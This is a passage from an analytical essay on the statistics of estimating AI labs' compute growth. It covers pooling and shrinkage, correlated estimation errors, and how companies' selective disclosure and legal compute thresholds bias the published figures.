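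Labs inside large firms may also differ from companies that rent their computing power. A parent company can move chips to its lab from advertising or cloud services much faster than a start-up can raise money to rent them, and can also take them back. Epoch AI describes Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI as labs within larger technology companies. In the capacity data for 2025, these three have a common growth rate of 3.2x, compared with 4.9x for OpenAI and Anthropic. The difference is 1.9 standard errors and accounts for most of *Q*.

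The apparent effect of that covariate depends on how the analyst classifies SpaceXAI, which was still xAI during 2025, before SpaceX acquired it. If the analyst groups it with OpenAI and Anthropic, those three grew 3.6x and the labs inside Google and Meta grew 3.9x, so the difference changes sign. With five developers, an analyst can find a characteristic that explains almost any pattern. It's safer to choose the groups before looking at the growth rates, and to use a covariate only if there is a reason for it beyond the data.

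### The objection that shrinkage hides outliers

Shrinkage changes the estimate most for a company that is growing unusually fast, which may be the company a regulator or competitor cares about most. With *τ* at 0.3 and a group rate of 5.4x, xAI's estimated growth would fall from 26x a year to 9.7x, with an interval of 6.6x to 14x. The separate estimate of 26x lies far outside that interval, even though four models and a lot of public information about xAI's data centres support very fast growth.

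This is a serious objection. Efron and Morris showed that shrinkage can reduce total error, but they acknowledged that it can also greatly increase the error for an individual. Roberto Clemente, whom they included because he was known to be an exceptional hitter, batted .400 in his first 45 attempts. Shrinkage predicted that he would bat only .290 for the rest of the season, but he batted .346.

Their remedy was to limit how far shrinkage could move any estimate, measured in standard errors. With a limit of about 0.7 standard errors, the prediction for Clemente was .351, almost exactly right. A limit of one standard error would stop xAI's estimate at about 18x. But the limit can also make a prediction worse. Thurman Munson started the same season at .178 and then batted .316, so his poor start was mostly bad luck, and limiting the shrinkage made the prediction for him less accurate.

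A heavy-tailed distribution for the growth rates handles outliers more naturally. Under a normal distribution, a growth rate far from the group's is almost impossible, so the model attributes most of the gap to measurement error. Under Student's *t* distribution with few degrees of freedom, such rates are rare but possible. With three degrees of freedom and the same scale of 0.3, xAI's estimate becomes 17x (8x to 35x) instead of 9.7x. The newcomer's estimate barely changes, from 6.8x to 7.2x, because 10x a year isn't extreme given its measurement error. But a few developers provide almost no information about how heavy the tails should be, so the analyst has to choose.

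It also helps to check whether an observation is plausible under the model. At a *τ* of 0.3, xAI's separate rate is 3.2 standard deviations from the group's, which would happen for roughly one developer in 700 if the model were right. A discrepancy that large suggests the company doesn't belong in the group or its data are wrong, and the analyst should investigate before shrinking its rate toward the group's.

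Reporting both the separate and the pooled estimate takes little effort and lets readers see how much the group has influenced the result. The two can also serve different purposes. The separate estimate of 26x better describes xAI's growth between 2023 and 2025, but as a forecast it would have been far too high even within that period, since the company's largest run grew only 2.5x a year between Grok 3 and Grok 4. The pooled estimate of 9.7x would also have been too high, but by a much smaller factor.

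## Can the data points be treated as independent?

Most of the intervals so far are calculated as if the errors in different estimates were independent, which is rarely true for AI developers. Analysts use the same assumptions to estimate the training compute of many models, the companies buy the same chips, and an estimate for one company sometimes helps to determine another's. These links can make a growth rate more or less certain than the usual formulas suggest, depending on which estimates share an error.

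### Sources of dependence

Models from the same developer often share a base model or a cluster. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, based on details of Grok 3's training and an assumption about how much xAI scaled up. If the figure for Grok 3 is 30% too high, the one for Grok 4 will be about 30% too high as well. The growth of 2.5x a year between the two models therefore mostly reflects the assumed scale-up. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as on Grok 3, but that doesn't determine the ratio of their total training compute.

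Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP avoids the most obvious double counting by leaving out fine-tuned variants of Llama 3.1 405B. But it has separate entries for o1 and o3, which may share a base model.

Estimates for different companies can depend on the same assumption. When a developer doesn't report utilisation, Epoch AI uses a value from comparable models of the same period. If analysts assume 40% and the true figure is 25%, all their hardware estimates for that period will be 1.6 times too high. Denain and Wu's Epoch AI study also applies the same utilisation and price ranges to several developers. The benchmark method has the same problem. Epoch AI used the same procedure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, so an error in its curves relating score to compute could affect all three estimates.

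Epoch AI's capacity estimate for Anthropic also depends on its model of OpenAI. To convert Anthropic's power at the end of 2025 into chips, Epoch AI assumed that Anthropic's Nvidia chips had the same mix of generations as OpenAI's. This link is weak because Anthropic also uses many Amazon and Google chips. If OpenAI's mix provided 10% less computing power per megawatt than Epoch AI thinks, Anthropic's estimate would fall by less than 3%. A stronger link is that OpenAI supplied the power figures for both companies. If OpenAI counts facility power rather than IT power, Epoch AI's estimates for both companies are too high.

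Some events affect the whole industry, such as the overheating that delayed GB200 installations in early 2025. Epoch AI uses the same range of installation delays for Google, Meta and OpenAI. By its figures, a delay of two quarters instead of one would lower the estimate of Google's working fleet by about 20%, Meta's by 16% and OpenAI's by up to 17%.

Leases create dependence in the opposite direction, because one company's gain is another's loss. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 covers roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. That is about 280,000 H100e. Given the two companies' capacities at the end of 2025, this transfer alone would make Anthropic grow 1.24x and SpaceXAI shrink by 44%, with no new chips installed. Anthropic's growth would then stem from a technical problem at SpaceX, which had trouble connecting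 the site to its other data centres because of latency and mismatched chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

Analysts can also count leased chips twice. 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that Anthropic's filing values its compute contract with SpaceX at up to $84.5 billion, while the terms in SpaceX's earlier filing imply at least $42.5 billion. If analysts use the larger amount to add capacity to Anthropic and the smaller one to subtract it from SpaceXAI, they will count some chips for both companies.

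### Filling gaps from the trend

If an analyst fills in a model's unpublished compute figure with the value the trend predicts, then uses the completed series to estimate the trend, the reasoning is circular. The added point lies exactly on the fitted line, so the slope doesn't change, but the confidence interval narrows as if the point were new evidence.

OpenAI's five substantial records since 2020 give growth of 3.8x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.3x to 6.3x. The fitted line reaches about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Adding GPT-5 at that value leaves the rate at 3.8x but narrows the interval to between 2.7x and 5.4x, even though a value taken from the line adds no information. The value is also probably too high, because it exceeds the estimate for GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5.

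The circularity is often less obvious. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, partly because the model could be on a similar scale to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Using that figure to test whether Anthropic was keeping up with OpenAI and xAI would assume part of the answer. Similarly, Epoch AI based its estimate of Google DeepMind's share of Google's chips in 2024 on its range for 2025, so the match between the lab's growth and the whole fleet's isn't evidence that the share was stable.

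It's usually best to leave the gap empty. An analyst who needs a complete series can fill the gap many times with random values from around the fitted line, allowing for uncertainty in the line, and combine the results. This adds no information, but it also doesn't make the interval too narrow.

### Effective sample size

Suppose *n* estimates fall into families of *m*, where a family is a group of estimates that share a source of error. If any two errors in the same family have correlation *ρ*, and errors in different families are independent, the average of all the estimates is as precise as the average of

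$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For twelve estimates in three families of four, with *ρ* at 0.7, this is 12/3.1, or 3.9. The twelve estimates carry about as much information on the average as four independent ones.

The correlation *ρ* is the variance of the shared error divided by the total error variance. If the standard deviation is a factor of 2 for the shared error and a factor of 1.6 for each model's own error, *ρ* is about 0.7.

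Adding more models from the same families barely helps. With three families and a *ρ* of 0.7, the effective number of independent data points can't exceed 3/0.7, or 4.3, even with hundreds of models. One estimate from a new family, based on different evidence, would help more.

### Why a slope needs its own calculation

The effective sample size applies to an average, such as the typical compute of a group of models, but growth is a slope. A slope gives negative weight to early models and positive weight to late ones, so an error shared by an early model and a late one partly cancels. Errors shared by two late models add up.

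For families of equal size, the variance of the slope is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat b) = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}\,\bigl[1+\rho\,(mR-1)\bigr]$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation of a single error and *R* is the share of the variation in release dates that lies between families rather than within them. If all the models in a family come out on the same day, *R* is 1 and the bracket becomes 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, as for an average. If every family has the same average date, *R* is 0 and the bracket is 1 − *ρ*, so correlation makes the slope more precise.

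The table shows the effect for twelve models released at even intervals over four years, again in three families of four with a *ρ* of 0.7. Each estimate has an error of 0.3 orders of magnitude, and the fitted rate is 5x a year.

| Arrangement | Standard error of the slope, relative to independent errors | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1.00 | 3.9x–6.5x |
| Families follow one another | 1.68 | 3.2x–7.7x |
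| Families alternate over the whole period | 0.68 | 4.2x–6.0x |

The two family arrangements have the same effective sample size for the average, 3.9, but the standard error of the slope is 2.5 times as large in one as in the other.

A single developer's model families mostly follow one another in time. OpenAI's GPT-3 models came first, then GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so errors shared within a generation make the growth rate less certain. Errors that apply equally to all of a company's models over the whole period, such as those from a lasting efficiency advantage, don't affect the estimated growth rate as long as the analyst gives each company its own starting level.

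### Errors that cancel in growth factors

With only two dates, the effect of shared error is easy to calculate. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the standard errors of log capacity at the start and end of a year, and *r* the correlation between the two errors. The standard error of log growth is

$$s_g = \sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2-2\,r\,s_1 s_2}$$

For OpenAI at the end of 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI's intervals imply standard errors of 0.171 and 0.170 on the natural-log scale. If these errors are independent, the standard error of log growth, *s_g*, is about 0.24. If they have a correlation of 0.8, *s_g* falls to about 0.11, and the 90% interval around growth of 4.5x narrows from 3.0x–6.7x to 3.8x–5.4x.

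A high correlation is plausible for OpenAI because both estimates use the same inputs. A mistake about what its power figures mean, or how much power the networking equipment draws, would shift both years' estimates by a similar factor, which would mostly cancel in the growth rate. Epoch AI describes only the rounding error as independent from year to year. The correlation should still be below 1, partly because the assumed installation delay affects the estimated mix of chips differently in each year.

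### Do the developers' growth rates differ?

The pooled calculation for 2025 found no clear differences in how fast the five developers' capacity grew, but it assumed independent errors. Its heterogeneity statistic, *Q*, is generally larger when the errors in growth are smaller. If all five developers grew at the same rate, *Q* would exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time.

| Correlation between a developer's errors in 2024 and 2025 | *Q* | Chance of a *Q* this large if all five grew equally |
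|---|---|---|
| Zero for all five | 4.3 | 37% |
| 0.8 for OpenAI, zero for the others | 6.1 | 19% |
| 0.8 for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta | 6.1 | 19% |
| The same, with 0.3 for SpaceXAI | 7.4 | 12% |
| 0.8 for all five | 21 | 0.03% |

An analyst who assumed an error correlation of 0.8 for every company would conclude from the ten capacity estimates that the developers' growth rates almost certainly differed. The same estimates don't support that conclusion if the errors are assumed to be independent.

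Epoch AI's estimation methods don't support a high correlation for all five. For Anthropic, Epoch AI used a method based on spending for 2024 and one based on power for 2025. These share no input, so a correlation near zero is reasonable.

For SpaceXAI, the main uncertainty is about Colossus 1 in 2024 and about Colossus 2, a different building, in 2025. Only the estimate of capacity at other sites is likely to have the same error in both years. Judging from Epoch AI's ranges, that estimate accounts for about a third of the variance in 2024 and a quarter in 2025, so even if its errors in the two years were perfectly correlated, the overall correlation would be about 0.3.

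Independence is harder to judge for Google DeepMind and Meta. An analyst who overestimates the lab's share of the parent company's chips in one year may well do so again the next, but the true share may also have changed. Whether we treat these data points as independent hardly affects *Q*, because both labs' growth was close to the average.

The fourth row of the table therefore fits the evidence best. It gives no clear sign that the developers differ, though the margin isn't large. With the lower SpaceXAI figure and narrower interval from Epoch AI's announcement, *Q* is about 9.2 on the same assumptions. A correlation of 0.8 for either Anthropic or SpaceXAI, alongside the other three companies, would also raise *Q*, to above 9.5. If the developers do differ, the main difference is that training compute grew faster at Anthropic and OpenAI than at SpaceXAI.

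### Resampling whole families

An ordinary bootstrap, such as the one in Epoch AI's analysis of what drives compute growth, resamples individual models, so it treats errors shared within a family as independent. Analysts can instead resample whole families, which keeps models with a common source of error together.

The method needs more families than most developers have. With three families, resampling can produce only ten different combinations, and so at most ten slopes, which is too few for a 90% interval to mean much. Only 22% of draws include all three families, and the 11% that repeat one family three times leave out growth between generations entirely.

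Another method, the wild bootstrap, keeps the release dates fixed and randomly flips the sign of each family's deviations from the line. Five families have only 32 possible combinations of signs, so a two-sided test can't give a p-value below 2/32, or about 6%, and no difference could be significant at the usual 5% level.

When data points are grouped by AI developer, the clusters are few and differ greatly in size. Econometricians have studied both problems at length, and *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a practical guide to statistics for grouped data, cites work on each.

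### Autocorrelated errors

A developer's successive models can also stay above or below its trend for a while, for example because a large cluster served several of them. The usual way to model this is to let each deviation depend on the one before:

$$u_i = \varphi\,u_{i-1} + \varepsilon_i$$

where *φ* is the correlation between neighbouring deviations and *εᵢ* is new, independent error. When release dates are uneven, *φ* should be smaller for longer gaps.

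With five evenly spaced models and a *φ* of 0.5, the true standard error of an ordinary fitted slope is only about 10% larger than with independent errors. But the fitted line also follows the correlated deviations, so the models look closer to the trend than they are. As a result, the usual formula typically underestimates the standard error by about a third.

The correction requires a value for *φ*, and five points are too few to estimate it. Fitting a line to so few points tends to make neighbouring deviations alternate in sign. Their average correlation is about −0.4 when the true errors are independent and about −0.3 when *φ* is 0.5, a difference far too small to detect. An analyst has to assume a value or take one from developers with longer records, and should report how the interval changes with *φ*.

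### A common yearly factor

For industry-wide events such as the GB200 delays, the hierarchical model can include a term *λ_y* that raises or lowers every developer's log compute in year *y*:

$$x_{ij} = a_j + b_j\,t_{ij} + \lambda_{y} + u_{ij}$$

If all five developers' chips arrived late in the same year, the delay then counts as one event instead of five. The shared term cancels when analysts compare developers, so their relative growth can be measured well even if the group's overall growth isn't.

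A steady rise in *λ_y* can't be distinguished from faster growth at every company, so the analyst has to assume that the yearly terms have no trend. With only one year of growth, as in the 2025 capacity data, the common factor can't be separated from the group's rate at all.

If all five growth factors share an error with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the natural-log scale, the interval around the common rate of 4.0x (with *τ* at 0.3) widens from 3.0x–5.5x to 2.6x–6.4x. Adding data from more developers would not reduce the shared error, but adding data from more years might.

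### Simulating all the developers together

The most direct way to account for dependence between the capacity estimates is to simulate all the companies and years together. Each run would draw one value for each shared input, such as the installation delay, the interpretation of OpenAI's power figures or the power needed for networking equipment, and use that value wherever the input applies. The analyst would then calculate growth factors and comparisons within each run, without having to choose a correlation such as 0.8.

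Some of Epoch AI's Monte Carlo models include dependence. Epoch AI assumes a correlation of 0.5 between Anthropic's spending totals for 2024 and 2025, and between DeepMind's shares of Google's cloud and internal computing. But it draws Google's holdings of Nvidia chips and of Google's own chips independently, while noting that the errors could be positively or negatively correlated.

Comparing companies using their separate intervals can give odd results. If the errors are independent, the intervals imply about an 8% chance that Anthropic had more capacity than OpenAI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that OpenAI had significantly more, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money that year. A joint simulation would probably reduce the 8%, since a mistake about what OpenAI's power figures mean would lower both estimates.

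A simulation can include only the links between data points that the analyst knows about, and some of those still require judgement. The interval for DeepMind's growth in 2025 is 1.7x to 8.3x if the errors in the two years' estimates are independent, and 2.6x to 5.6x if their correlation is 0.8. To choose between these assumptions, the analyst has to judge how much Google's allocation to the lab could have changed in a year.

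## What happens when developers choose what to disclose?

Analysts can use simulation to account for errors in the figures they have, but not for the figures that developers never publish. A company may withhold a model's training compute because it is unusually high or low. Such selective disclosure distorts an estimated growth rate mainly when the company's disclosure habits change over time.

### What companies publish about compute

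The most systematic record of what AI companies publish is an annual index by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 one-point indicators, of which 34 cover the resources behind a company's flagship model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six. Two team members scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by an average of 9.7 points.

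The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, which the researchers usually give as 40. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and several of the revised ones are stricter. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the researchers' own summary, includes this caveat with the comparison.

Much of the fall in the average score comes from adding companies that disclose little. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the newcomers DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 32 and 26, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been 49. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% a year earlier to 30%.

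Some companies clearly became less open. AI21 Labs published its flagship model's training compute in 2024 (6.00 × 10²³ FLOP) but not in 2025, as Wan and colleagues note. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and it released no technical report for Llama 4. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 late.

Nine of the indicators concern compute, including the amount used for the final run, the hardware, the training time and the energy use.

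| Company and flagship model | Compute indicators met, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| IBM (Granite 3.3), Writer (Palmyra X5) | 9 |
| DeepSeek (R1) | 4 |
| AI21 Labs (Jamba 1.6), Meta (Llama 4) | 2 |
| Alibaba (Qwen 3), Amazon (Nova Premier), Google (Gemini 2.5), xAI (Grok 3) | 1 |
| Anthropic (Claude 4), Midjourney (V7), Mistral (Medium 3), OpenAI (o3) | 0 |

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI together met four of a possible 45 disclosure criteria. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used for their final training runs, and their models are small. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run, whereas training GPT-4.5 probably cost OpenAI several hundred million dollars. Wan and colleagues found that the developers of the models with the highest compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, disclosed the least.

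That comparison is between companies, so it doesn't prove that the estimated growth rate for any one company is biased. Analysts can also sometimes estimate training compute for a company with a low score. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta publish their models' weights and the size of their training data, so analysts can calculate the number of training operations without a compute figure from the company.

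No later edition seems to have appeared by mid-October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported the 2025 results. Wan and colleagues published the 2025 edition in a journal in 2026, without new scores.

### Whether silence is informative

Economists have a well-known argument that a company's silence reveals bad news. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both published in 1981, present versions of it.

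Suppose five companies have trained models with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and investors think more compute is better. If all five stay silent, investors assume the average, 3 × 10²⁵, for each. The companies with 4 and 5 therefore gain by publishing. The average of the remaining three is 2, so the company with 3 publishes as well. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the company with 2 also publishes, and investors can infer that the last one has the least. Economists call this unravelling.

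The argument that companies will voluntarily disclose even unfavorable figures assumes that they know their own figures, that publishing costs nothing, that investors can trust what they read, and that everyone agrees on which figures are good news.

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) explains why some companies stay silent when publishing harms them, for example by helping competitors. Suppose training compute is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and publishing harms a company as much as if investors lowered their estimate of its compute by 2 × 10²⁵. Companies then publish only figures above 4 × 10²⁵. Investors assume that silent companies average 2 × 10²⁵, so a company with exactly 4 × 10²⁵ would raise their estimate by 2 × 10²⁵ if it published, which would only offset the harm. If the harm rises to 5 × 10²⁵ or more, nobody publishes, so the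 average for silent companies is the average for all companies and investors learn nothing from silence.

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) shows that companies can also stay silent when publishing is free, as long as investors aren't sure the company knows its own figure. Investors then can't tell a company with a low figure from one that has nothing to report. In the same example, if there is a 25% chance that a company doesn't know its figure, companies that do know theirs publish only figures above about 3.3 × 10²⁵.

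Verrecchia's explanation fits AI developers better than Dye's. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies that invest heavily in computing come to see it as a competitive advantage and deliberately keep it secret. A developer surely knows how much compute it used to train its own model, so Dye's argument doesn't apply well to training compute. It applies better to energy use, because a company that rents its chips may depend on the cloud provider for energy data.

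Developers may have reasons to disclose low compute figures as well as high ones. A large training run can impress investors and potential employees, but a small one can show that a company is efficient or keep a model below a regulatory threshold. A company might therefore publish only its highest figures in one year and only its lowest in another.

Developers may sometimes withhold information for reasons unrelated to how much compute they used. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A company that withholds its token count for this reason also prevents outsiders from calculating its compute.

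If unravelling worked here, the companies with the largest runs would publish their totals. xAI probably had the largest run, Grok 3, when the researchers scored it, yet it met only one compute indicator, which was not the one for total compute. The drawbacks of disclosure therefore seem large enough to keep nearly all the large developers silent, so we can infer little from any one company's silence. We could infer more if a company that had regularly published a figure suddenly stopped.

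### Motives and penalties for error

The figures that companies do publish also need careful reading, because each has a purpose. Some have legal consequences if they are wrong.

| Figure | Likely motive | Penalty for an error | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's power, 2023 to 2025 | To show that more compute brings more revenue | Mostly reputation, unless it misled investors | Reported cloud spending |
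| OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power | To persuade investors that OpenAI is ahead | Small | Anthropic's spending and known data centres |
| xAI's chip counts | To attract investors, staff and customers | Mostly reputation | Size and power supply of the sites |
| DeepSeek's cost for V3 | To demonstrate efficiency | Mostly reputation | Model size, tokens and chip-hours |
| SpaceX's listing documents | To sell shares | Legal liability | Size and power supply of the sites |
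| MiniMax's and Z.ai's listing documents | To sell shares | Legal liability | Published details of their models |

Friar uses OpenAI's power figures to argue that the company's revenue "directly tracks available compute", comparing them with annual recurring revenue of $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. The published numbers give $10 billion of revenue per gigawatt in 2023 and 2024, and about $10.5 billion in 2025. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because the 2023 power figure is rounded, and the true ratio for that year could be anywhere from $8 billion to $13 billion.

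OpenAI had an interest in reporting fast growth. It published the series after two years in which capacity had roughly tripled each year, and it might not have done so after a slow year. But it repeated the figures to investors in an April 2026 memo, according to taekim, and even private companies can face fraud claims if they mislead investors. The figures are therefore probably accurate on OpenAI's own definition of capacity.

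The memo's estimate of Anthropic's capacity is less reliable because OpenAI was describing a competitor to people it wanted as investors. The memo's subject line, according to taekim, was "Compute is the ballgame". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent it shortly after Anthropic announced a more powerful model, Mythos. Both companies were considering a stock market listing at the time.

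OpenAI's estimate of 1.4 GW for Anthropic in 2025 is already high relative to Anthropic's reported spending, which was only 42% of OpenAI's. OpenAI could have defended a lower number if it had wanted to make Anthropic look small. There is more reason to doubt the forecast. OpenAI's memo forecasts that Anthropic will reach 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027, which is growth of 2.2x to 2.4x a year, and presents OpenAI's lead as widening. A high starting point and a low endpoint would both support that argument by making Anthropic's growth look slower.

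Anthropic didn't publicly correct the estimate. When reporters asked for comment, it referred them to its chief financial officer's remarks about a deal with Google and Broadcom for about 3.5 GW starting in 2027, according to Quartz. Those remarks neither confirm nor contradict the 1.4 GW estimate.

Epoch AI calls the estimate in OpenAI's memo "potentially-biased" but centres its own range almost exactly on it, allowing for a larger error without assuming the estimate is too high or too low. If the true figure was 1.6 GW, Anthropic's capacity grew about 6.6x in 2025 instead of 5.7x.

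xAI had a commercial reason to announce its chip counts, since a large cluster helps a new company attract money and staff. Such announcements can blur the difference between chips that a company has ordered, installed and switched on. But exaggerating would have been risky, because outsiders can see the buildings and the power equipment. SpaceX later listed its shares, raising $86 billion in June 2026 according to Hindustan Times. The capacity it reported fits Epoch AI's chip count for the Colossus sites, which makes xAI's earlier announcements more credible.

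DeepSeek's figure for the cost of training V3 was accurate but widely misunderstood. In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 at $2 an hour. DeepSeek explained in the report that this covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. Many commentators still compared it with other companies' total budgets.

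The chip-hours DeepSeek disclosed for V3 are plausible. H800s running at their 16-bit peak speed for that long could perform 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An operation count puts V3's training at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies 33% utilisation. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and utilisation is half as high when measured against the 8-bit peak, which is twice the 16-bit one. If V3's final run took the same share of research and development compute spending as final runs did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai (9.6% to 22.6%), DeepSeek's total spending on that compute was between $25 million and $58 million.

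Listing documents are more trustworthy than announcements because companies are liable for false statements in them. In the United States, investors who bought shares in an offering can sue over a material error in the registration statement without proving that the company intended it. Denain and Wu called such documents their best source so far on R&D compute and hoped for more from OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic.

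Accurate documents can still leave out what an analyst needs. MiniMax and Z.ai reported spending rather than FLOP, and their documents didn't cover all of 2025. Anthropic redacted the total of its computing commitments from its public filing, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), so outside estimates vary. Reuters gave at least $518 billion over a decade, based on an earlier confidential version, while MarketWatch counted up to $807 billion of potential spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also estimates roughly $800 billion.

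Comparisons are also uneven because developers go public at different times. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027, so for now analysts have to compare figures from Anthropic's prospectus with OpenAI's voluntary statements and leaked numbers.

### Compute thresholds in law

Developers may also have to report their compute to governments. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, which gives its developer extra safety duties. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk despite the compute.

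Most of this information stays confidential. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not their compute. Developers record compute in technical documentation, which regulators can request. They face fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving the Commission incorrect information. Outside analysts therefore can't see the figures that developers have the strongest legal incentive to report accurately.

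California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They must publish a transparency report when they release such a model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Developers don't have to disclose training compute in either document. They send incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and these are exempt from public-records requests. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's law, including the compute threshold. It requires public safety frameworks and incident reports to the state, but not public compute figures.

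The thresholds could still help analysts a little. If a model is on the EU list because of its compute, that compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, which a statistical model can use as a lower limit. Two dated crossings would be more useful. If a company passed 10²⁵ FLOP and then 10²⁶ FLOP 17 months later, its training compute grew by a factor of 10^(12/17), or about 5.1, per year. No public record currently gives both dates, and developers might count operations differently under the two laws.

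The thresholds also give companies near them a reason to withhold a figure or keep a run small. Suppose a company publishes only figures below 10²⁵ FLOP, its training compute grows 5x a year, and its models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude. When the trend reaches the threshold, the company publishes figures for half its models. Six months later it publishes about one in eight, and after a year, about one in 100. The published figures would appear to grow more slowly for a short time and then stop. This would matter less for OpenAI or xAI, whose largest runs are already far above both thresholds, than for a company that is catching up.

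### Data missing not at random

Donald Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) provides the standard way to describe these gaps. The data are missing at random if the probability that a company publishes a model's compute depends only on things the analyst observes, such as the company and the release date. They are missing not at random if that probability also depends on how much compute the model used.

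When a company hides all its token counts after a copyright lawsuit, analysts have fewer data points, but the remaining ones aren't biased as a result. Selective disclosure does bias the published data. Analysts can't tell from that data alone which kind of gap they are dealing with, because they would need the missing figures to check. They have to rely on outside evidence about why companies publish.

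The effect on a growth rate can be calculated. Suppose log compute follows a trend with normal scatter:

$$y_i = a + b\,t_i + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim \mathrm{Normal}(0,\ \omega^2)$$

If a company publishes only models above its trend, the average published deviation is

$$\mathrm{E}[u \mid u>0] = \omega\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,\omega$$

With *ω* at 0.3, the published models are on average 0.24 orders of magnitude above the trend, which is about 1.7 times as much compute. If the company follows the same disclosure rule every year, the whole fitted line moves up by 0.24, but its slope, which is the estimated growth rate, stays the same.

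A disclosure rule that changes over time affects the estimated slope. Suppose a company's training compute grows 5x a year, and over three years the company gradually shifts from publishing every model to publishing only those above the trend. The published models' average deviation from the trend rises from 0 to 0.24 in log10 units, which adds 0.08 a year to the slope. The apparent growth rate is then 5 × 10^0.08, or about 6.0x a year.

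| Change in what the company publishes over three years | Apparent growth when the true rate is 5x |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0x |
| From all models to only those above the trend | 6.0x |
| From all models to only those below it | 4.2x |
| From only those above the trend to only those below it | 3.5x |
| From only those below the trend to only those above it | 7.2x |

These figures assume a gradual change. If the company abruptly stopped publishing below-trend models halfway through the three years, the apparent rate would be about 6.5x instead of 6.0x, because all the later models would be above trend. More scatter also raises the apparent rate, to 6.8x for a gradual shift to only above-trend models with *ω* at 0.5. A longer record lowers it, to 5.6x for the same shift over five years with *ω* at 0.3.

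Selective disclosure also makes the data look more precise than they are. If all the published models are above the trend, their scatter is 0.18 instead of 0.3, so an analyst who estimates the error from them gets a narrower interval around a biased growth rate.

The same arithmetic applies when analysts choose which models to include, for example by keeping only a company's record-setting models. But analysts can put the excluded models back and refit the line, which isn't possible when the company never published the figures.

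### Correcting for missing figures

Several methods can correct a growth rate for selective disclosure. Each replaces the missing data with an assumption.

One is to model the decision to publish along with the compute, as James Heckman did for other types of economic data in *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1979). If the unexplained parts of the two are jointly normal with correlation *ρ*, then

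$$\mathrm{E}[y_i \mid \text{published}] = a + b\,t_i + \rho\,\omega\,\frac{\phi(z_i)}{\Phi(z_i)}$$

Here *Φ*(*zᵢ*) is the probability of publication and *φ* the height of the normal curve at *zᵢ*. The last term is the average bias in the published figures. It grows as publication becomes rarer, unless *ρ* is zero. Suppose a company goes from publishing 80% of its figures to 20% over three years, with *ω* at 0.3. True growth of 5x a year will then look like 5.6x if *ρ* is 0.5, and 4.4x if *ρ* is −0.5.

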